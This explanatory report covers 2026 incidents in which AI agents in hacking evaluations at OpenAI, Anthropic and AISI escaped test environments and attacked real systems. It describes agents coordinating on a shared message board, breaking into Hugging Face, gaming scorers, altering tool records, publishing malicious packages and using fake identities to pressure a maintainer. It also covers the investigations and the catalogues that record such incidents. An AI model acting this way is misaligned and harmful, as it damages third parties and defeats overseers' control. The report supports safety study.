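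OpenAI has started to fill this gap with about 120,000 records of its own employees using Codex. An unreleased agent repeats the recorded work, but it could do real damage on live systems, so another language model simulates the responses of its tools. The simulating model can use the original record, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When it had all of these, a model asked to tell real records from simulated ones did no better than chance. In this test, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

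OpenAI also used a new monitoring system to replay a small set of internal environments where an agent had previously taken misaligned actions. The system caught considerably more of the actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other live machines assigned to the same employee. It then tried and failed to get into other employees' machines, without a good reason.

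## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got into other people's machines, which the agent in that replay had failed to do. They escaped a test environment that had no direct internet connection, traded notes on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were trying to pass a benchmark, and no person directed them to do any of this.

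On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside account based on OpenAI's records. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

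### The test

The benchmark, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, each task pairs a program with a specific real-world vulnerability that the agent must use to retrieve a flag. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the two best agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and solved 157 and 120 of almost 900 tasks, respectively, within a two-hour limit.

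Many of the rest may have no intended solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack through the specified vulnerability. The developers did not plan this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is serious enough to exploit.

OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it turned off the filters its products use to block hacking. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all used the same package service. The service therefore gave them access to a machine that could go online and a place where one agent could leave something for another to find.

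About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Two months of warnings

The behaviour started during training, on tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI traced one early case to May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to reach the internet through the package service. It failed, but accidentally left a file in the service. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this the next day and started writing their own. OpenAI had given all the agents the same login, so they could do this without breaking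 into anything.

By May 26, agents had found a way onto the internet through the service. More than six weeks before the intrusion, agents in an unrelated experiment were already using Hugging Face login tokens they had found exposed in public. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

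The agents then sent the service so much traffic that it crashed late on July 4. Investigators found signs of an administrator-level takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board, and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

OpenAI says that the leaders of this response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the company's responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the company failed to pass that information on. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could have". "Should" is the better word, given the June 27 alert. OpenAI has since changed its rules for escalating such alerts.

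### From a request for help to a break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new ExploitGym runs. By July 8, some had regained internet access by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service.

That evening, one agent concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program threw away the only output that the specified flaw could affect. It had noticed traces of other agents in the package service, so it left a request for help. Another agent that found the new message board reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages.

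The agents first tried to help each other solve tasks, but soon moved on to ways of cheating that would work for all of them. On July 9, they took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it to go online more conveniently. Modal's own platform remained secure. On July 10, an agent looking for a way into private datasets found working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

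Early on July 11, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose some of the server's credentials. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, another agent began running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code in 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private benchmark data and placed some of it in public datasets.

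The attack shrank partly by accident when a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on July 16. The company reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

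Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's research systems. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. They also took full control of a cluster of research machines. A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity that day, and OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. Three minutes before the stoppage began, according to OpenAI's log, agents had captured a flag by solving the intended challenge.

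On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face logins among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that agents had used exposed logins for four accounts on four other services during the incident.

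### Why the agents kept going

Task difficulty was the clearest cause. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in its version of ExploitGym. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

The agents may have been highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) infers from the 93%, but the figure could be that high even if they weren't. As in the controlled comparisons, harder tasks can lead to more cheating without making agents more willing to cheat, because fewer agents finish honestly.

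The figures also suggest that earlier ExploitGym scores included shortcuts. If 30% to 40% of OpenAI's 898 tasks were impossible by the intended route, that would be about 270 to 360 tasks. OpenAI's models had failed to answer only 198, so they would have found the right flag for at least 70 impossible tasks by some other route. This is only a possibility, because the developers' estimate may be too high or may not apply exactly to OpenAI's version.

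OpenAI gave the agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than any in its products, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to use the message board. This fits the prediction that longer runs bring more encounters with shortcuts, although here the agents encountered each other as well as leaked answers. Large budgets also let agents organise. Roughly ten hours after the board appeared, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more budget left. The founder handed over its notes, and the newcomer issued about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

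#### Shortcuts that training rewarded

OpenAI also reviewed the internal model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, using a tool that let it compare outputs. It found a flaw in the tool, copied the original into its submission and received a reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent gave itself control of the machine and changed the time directly, which also earned a reward.

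Probing of this kind became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI attributes the communication to training in which agents used an approved tool to work together. The model's training also overlapped with the period when the first message board was active, so it may have learned to expect one.

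This history makes the later conduct less surprising, but OpenAI says only that the rewarded probing "may have contributed" to it. OpenAI found this history by searching old reasoning with monitors it had improved after learning what to look for. A comparison with a model trained without those rewards would give stronger evidence of whether they contributed.

#### The right answer, for the wrong scorer

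Most agents already had the correct flag. Some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code once they were online, and within hours the board contained a method for working out any task's flag without attacking the target program.

The agents didn't stop once they had their flags, because the paper describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended vulnerability. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained another way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early, and warned newcomers not to look. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

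If the agents had known this, they could have achieved perfect scores, perhaps without breaking into Hugging Face, and OpenAI would have had a badly misleading measurement and fewer signs that anything was wrong. The second check is a sensible defence against copied flags, but it also gave an agent with an impossible task and no accepted way to give up a reason to try something more drastic.

### The outside investigation

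Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited chains of thought and a copy of the main message board with 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

They found that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and July 13, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on it when the attack began growing quickly joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. A behavior can therefore be rare across all agents but very common among those that encounter a particular opportunity.

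OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A later check suggested that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test the larger set, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and nearly all the rest to a particular agent.

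The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in at OpenAI and the quality of the company's response. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, and the investigators could not run the internal model. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

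A more serious limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, did most of the reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They caught it making mistakes, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The message count is fairly reliable because it comes mainly from searches for text patterns, but the findings about the agents' goals depend much more on the model's judgement.

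### Agents that knew, and agents that declined

The instructions told agents to use only the specified vulnerability. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described the attack as outside their task, and found none that concluded it was allowed. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

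The agents' reasoning is better evidence of awareness than most audits provide, because many transcripts contain no reasoning about the shortcut. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic scorers and security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans, so the evidence doesn't show that they set out to deceive people.

Some agents treated messages from other agents as permission. OpenAI describes one that stopped because it doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead, reasoning that "authorization" had arrived.

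Several agents also agreed to risky experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but might teach the others how the scorer worked. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, though at least one volunteer had a great deal. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." The simple theory that each agent picks whatever gives it the highest score does not predict this.

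A few agents refused to take part. One saw others breaking into Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" and said "We won't." Another posted that it declined to join. Some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it.

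One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen logins. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. They searched every transcript for attempts to warn a person and found that between three and six agents had considered it, but none had done so. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anybody.

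### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

The two investigations disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face, and they drew on different evidence.

| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to July 19, including training | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Evidence | Its own systems and logs, and millions of training and test runs | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main board |
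| Main motive | Looking up solutions was "a primary driver" | Mainly to understand the scorer |
| Tampering with records | No effect on the logs that graders or monitors see | Altered tool results in about 7% of transcripts |

OpenAI has emphasised the models' search for solutions since its first disclosure, which described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting a solution or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

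The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and the categories overlap, since another agent's transcript could show both a solution and how it was scored. Even so, the investigators' explanation fits the attack better than OpenAI's. Many of the agents were confident that their tasks had no solution, and most already had the flag. OpenAI's explanation better fits the earlier stage, when agents first went online to look for help, and OpenAI also describes how worries about the scorer led them to continue.

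The difference affects what a designer would need to fix. Agents looking for a stored solution are engaging in solution contamination, and removing the solutions from places they can reach would prevent this. Agents trying to fool the scorer are engaging in grader gaming, and they would still have had a reason to break in if Hugging Face had held no answers.

The disagreement about records is harder to settle. Some agents found ways to make the recorded result of a tool call differ from what had happened. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts with such changes, all of which appear to have been small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators, or if OpenAI's review missed the altered ones.

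## Incidents at Anthropic, AISI and other developers

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had attacked anyone during tests. Anthropic began its review on July 23, found signs of internet access that day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model gained access to the real systems of an outside organisation in 6 of 141,006 runs. Four of these runs hit the same company, so the six runs made up three incidents.

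In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident dates from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to hacking. It filtered these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. According to Anthropic, the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

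All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks from one partner, Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where an agent could look for the flag. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so these agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products were off.

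### What the Claude agents did

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then searched more widely, and found and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. It made the same mistake in three other runs. Across the four runs, it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. The model recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the most aggressive run, it ended the attack when the company's service stopped responding.

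Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. It spent most of the run trying to get a PyPI account, and at one point looked for a phone number to register with and money to pay for the number. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that install new packages to scan them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into the vendor's live database.

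Early in that run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. When scanners began installing the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target halfway through the task because the target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the internet. It used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether what it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and tried to get into several. It got into one, where it downloaded files and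 left a program for controlling the machine remotely. Much later, it recognised a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, changed the settings and read one person's private information. It briefly considered whether such machines were unrelated to the exercise, but continued until its token budget ran out. Anthropic considers this case the least worrying because the agent tried to stop. That is partly fair, but the agent could also have done nothing when it was unable to quit.

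### AISI's incident

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, both so they could download tools and so it could measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. From July 25 to 28, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

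Most of the 19 were part of a sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, proposed the code, and then created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code inside. One recipient was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

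iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 mistook two developers with no connection to the project for legitimate targets because keywords and internet records happened to match.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. The agents all had access to the same public website, though nobody had connected them to each other. OpenAI's agents had found each other in much the same way, through a shared package service.

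AISI had not instructed the agents against using the internet to act on outside systems or against deceiving people. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to wrongly believe that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. But agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

AISI found no resulting harm, and none of its agents tried to break out of their sandbox, although one had tried to in its separate study of cheating. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on somebody being careful.

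### Cases elsewhere

Meta may have had a similar incident. On August 5, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists it alongside the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases. Alibaba had earlier reported unexpected network activity while training its ROME agent, so this behaviour is worth looking for in training as well as in evaluations. At the end of August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

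The better-documented cases differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Case | Internet access intended? | What the agent was told | Could it solve the task as intended? | Did it recognise a real target? | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, four runs | No | No internet; nothing about scope | Unclear; it never found the flag | Yes, and continued | Anthropic, in its July review |
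| Anthropic: Mythos 5 | No | The same | Unclear; publishing a package may have been the intended solution | Briefly, then decided it was simulated | Anthropic, in July; PyPI removed the package |
| Anthropic: internal research model | No | The same | Not after its target shut down | Yes, late, and stopped | Anthropic, in July |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | No | The same | Not after it cut off its target | Considered it, and continued | Anthropic, in August |
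| AISI: Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | No limits on using the internet or deceiving people | Yes, but some prompts suggested otherwise | Uncertain | AISI's security team; the maintainer spotted the malicious code |
| OpenAI: ExploitGym agents | No | To use only the specified vulnerability | Often not | Many did and continued; a few declined | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

The last column suggests that victims can't be relied on to raise the alarm. None of the organisations in Anthropic's July report had detected the intrusions, and the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI had no monitoring of the evaluation itself, but caught its incident within days because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network.

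### Why the two rates are not comparable

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 is about 0.004%, and AISI's 10 in 122 is 8.2%. Treating these figures as comparable rates would imply that AISI's agents were nearly 2,000 times as likely to misbehave as Anthropic's, although one of the models was the same.

Much of the gap comes from the denominators. All of AISI's runs were attempts at one hard exercise with a live internet connection. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs, across many kinds of cyber evaluation, in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access. It does not report in how many of them the agent had a working route to the internet and was stuck on its task. If that was true of only 600, the rate among them would be 1%. The six cases also come from three tasks, so Anthropic's overall rate depends heavily on how often it ran those three.

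Anthropic's July report counted runs in which an agent gained unauthorised access to someone's real system, so a failed attempt to trick a maintainer would not qualify as an incident. AISI counted actions outside the test's scope, including failed ones, and the most serious attempts it recorded all failed. The search methods also differed. AISI combined automated scans with expert reading of a set small enough to check in full, while Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed a group of transcripts.

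AISI's 8.2% also describes its own agents poorly, because the rate varied widely by model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the five remaining models in none of their 44 combined runs. If those 44 runs were evenly divided, each model had about nine, and a model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would take none in nine runs about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which they were not, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

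### Model fault or test fault

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the agents had been told to attack a target and that they were offline, so they could reasonably treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Capture-the-flag designers fill their networks with realistic detail, so a target that looks real may well be fake. No agent pursued a goal of its own, and the newest of the three models stopped when it detected that it was outside the exercise.

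AISI attributed more of the behaviour to the models. It accepted that its design choices had partly enabled it, but the misconfigured prompts could not explain the runs in which agents had a proper solution available.

The two positions have since moved closer together. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, which Anthropic later named recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. In October, AISI (2026) likewise described alignment failures as a contributing cause.

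#### Agents that knew the target was real

The July explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs least well. These agents had stopped believing the false statement that they were offline, so it could no longer excuse an attack on a real company.

They may still have thought that the attack was allowed. Anthropic tested this by going back to points in the transcript, editing what the model saw and letting it continue. Opus 4.7 acted against the real site in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a registration record showing that the business was several years old made little difference (67%), which is consistent with the model already knowing that the company was real. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read from the site without changing anything. An explicit note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

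This is good evidence for part of the view that the test was at fault, because one sentence about scope would probably have protected the company. But it does not clear the model, which questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. It assumed it had permission because the site was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it to attack a real company's production system, it answered every time that nobody had.

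#### Whether Mythos 5 believed in the simulation

Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of bias. However, Anthropic may have caused some of the gap itself, because removing the context also removed the false statement about internet access.

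In another test, Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the agent had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. The prompt was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the decline. The agent also admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27%, against 13% otherwise).

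Anthropic then strengthened the evidence that the internet was real when the agent was about to commit to its plan. The share of replays in which the agent said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation could still have been sincere, because a model can admit that something may be real and still think a simulation much more likely. Either way, it was willing to attack while unsure whether the target was real, which is reckless. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

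Anthropic also looked for doubts that the model had not written down, using a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the description contained a signal that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak.

A misconfigured connection cannot explain AISI's incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 again often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The model can therefore reach the same convenient conclusion without Anthropic's misconfiguration, although AISI still cannot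 say when the original agent understood that it was acting on the real world.

#### The agent that stopped

Anthropic's July report treated the internal research model's decision to stop as grounds for cautious optimism. Replays from the same point were much less encouraging, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of them. It might have stopped later in the other replays if each action gave it another independent chance to reconsider, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it does.

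Anthropic got far better results by adding an instruction to the test that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. With this instruction, the model stopped within four turns of finding its target gone in every replay. The lack of an accepted way to quit seems to have influenced this model's behavior more than any goal of attacking.

#### Same situation, different model

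If the test alone explained the behavior, other models in the same position should behave similarly. Anthropic gave other models the transcripts up to the point where each agent was about to do something harmful and had them choose the next step. The percentages show how often each model avoided the harmful action, and most are approximate.

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
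| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 48% | 82% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |

Each row uses the same test, so the differences within it come from the models. Each result covers only a single step, taken after the model was given a history it had not produced, and may not predict what a newer model would do over 30 hours of its own work. Longer simulated tests found differences in the same direction. In a misconfigured capture-the-flag scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, because the test used another model to draw out bad behaviour.

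Some of the difference may come from a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a follow-up, it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider range of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

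Anthropic also tested whether rewarded shortcuts could have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real training environments with exploitable flaws, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack. This version attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. The result supports OpenAI's suspicion about its own training, but the exploits in the simulation were deliberately easy, and the test used a Claude model rather than one of OpenAI's.

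The replays support AISI's interpretation more than Anthropic's original one. Faults in the tests gave agents a route to real systems and, in at least two of Anthropic's cases, left them with no honest way to finish. Correcting those faults would have prevented most of the damage. But models given identical faults behaved very differently, so operational faults alone cannot explain the incidents. In Scientific American, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn calls AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thinks that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

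### Newer models and outside reviews

Investigators still disagree about how much newer models have improved. Anthropic attributes the lower rates in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 to changes in training, but acknowledges that these models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement comes from training or from the models' awareness that they are being evaluated.

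In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than either of two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Luo and colleagues found no confirmed violations by GPT-6 Astra in their audit of SWE-Bench Pro, so a clean record on coding tasks is weak evidence of how a model will treat outside systems during a hacking exercise.

Most of the detailed evidence about the Claude incidents comes from Anthropic, which built the models and relied heavily on other models to classify their answers. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on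 October 20, is a separate review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report for August. AISI also planned a METR review of its incident and was still settling the scope when it published its own account in August.

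## How cases are catalogued

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has one entry for the attack on Hugging Face, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has at least eight. The catalogues define a case differently, so counting their entries would give very different estimates of how often agents misbehave.

### What counts as one entry

Victoria Krakovna started a list of gamed specifications in 2018 by merging several scattered collections. The post that launched it, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Anyone can submit an example through a form, and Krakovna decides whether it fits. Each trick gets one entry, however often a program used it, so the list is good evidence that a kind of gaming exists but not of how common it is.

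Each entry in the AI Incident Database covers an event and lists the alleged developer, deployer and victim, along with news stories and company statements about it. Human editors write the entries. *Incident 1604*, on the Hugging Face attack, lists one editor and links to 12 reports. An earlier version of that entry (AI Incident Database, 2026) gives its creation date as July 22, the day after OpenAI admitted its role, so the numbering had passed 1,600 by then. In June and July 2025, the database added over sixty incidents, or about one a day. Editors group repeats of a known case under the first entry as "variants". Ordinary entries evidently need a report published elsewhere, but variants don't.

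The OECD's monitor relies on language models instead of editors, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models sort each group into incident, hazard or unrelated. An incident has led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The models then sort the individual articles, and the group gets the most common label. The page gives the output as around 10 entries a day in one place and 30 in another, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year.

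Other catalogues start from what an agent did. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience search publicly available material for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They want evidence from real use because laboratory tests may show behaviours that never occur outside the laboratory.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026, all of agents that clearly acted against the user's intention. METR grades each case on two four-tier scales, one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope) and one for deception. Claude Opus 4.7 then places the case within its tier, although it was the agent in seven of the 44.

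Evaluators' classifications use smaller units. CAISI sorts single runs into solution contamination and grader gaming, and AISI counted 19 separate actions in 10 runs.

The table compares how these schemes treat the Hugging Face attack and an agent that only copied a published answer. Where a catalogue has no entry for one of these cases, the result is inferred from the catalogue's rules.

| Catalogue | One entry is | Hugging Face attack | Copied answer |
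|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's list | A behaviour | Perhaps one, for working out the flags | One, covering every agent that does it |
| AI Incident Database | An event reported elsewhere | One | Probably none |
| OECD monitor | A group of news stories | At least eight | None |
| *Scheming in the wild* | A case of covert misbehaviour | Uncertain | Only if the agent hid it |
| METR's catalogue | A deliberate act against the user's intention | Probably one | Few of those METR finds |
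| CAISI's audit | A run that passed by an unintended route | Only runs that ended in such a pass | One per run |

### The Hugging Face attack, counted once or eight times

A single entry keeps the details of a case in one place, and an editor can add to it. The notes in the AI Incident Database now record that the agents created nearly a million shortened web links for the attack and that researchers at Parse published a technical reconstruction in September.

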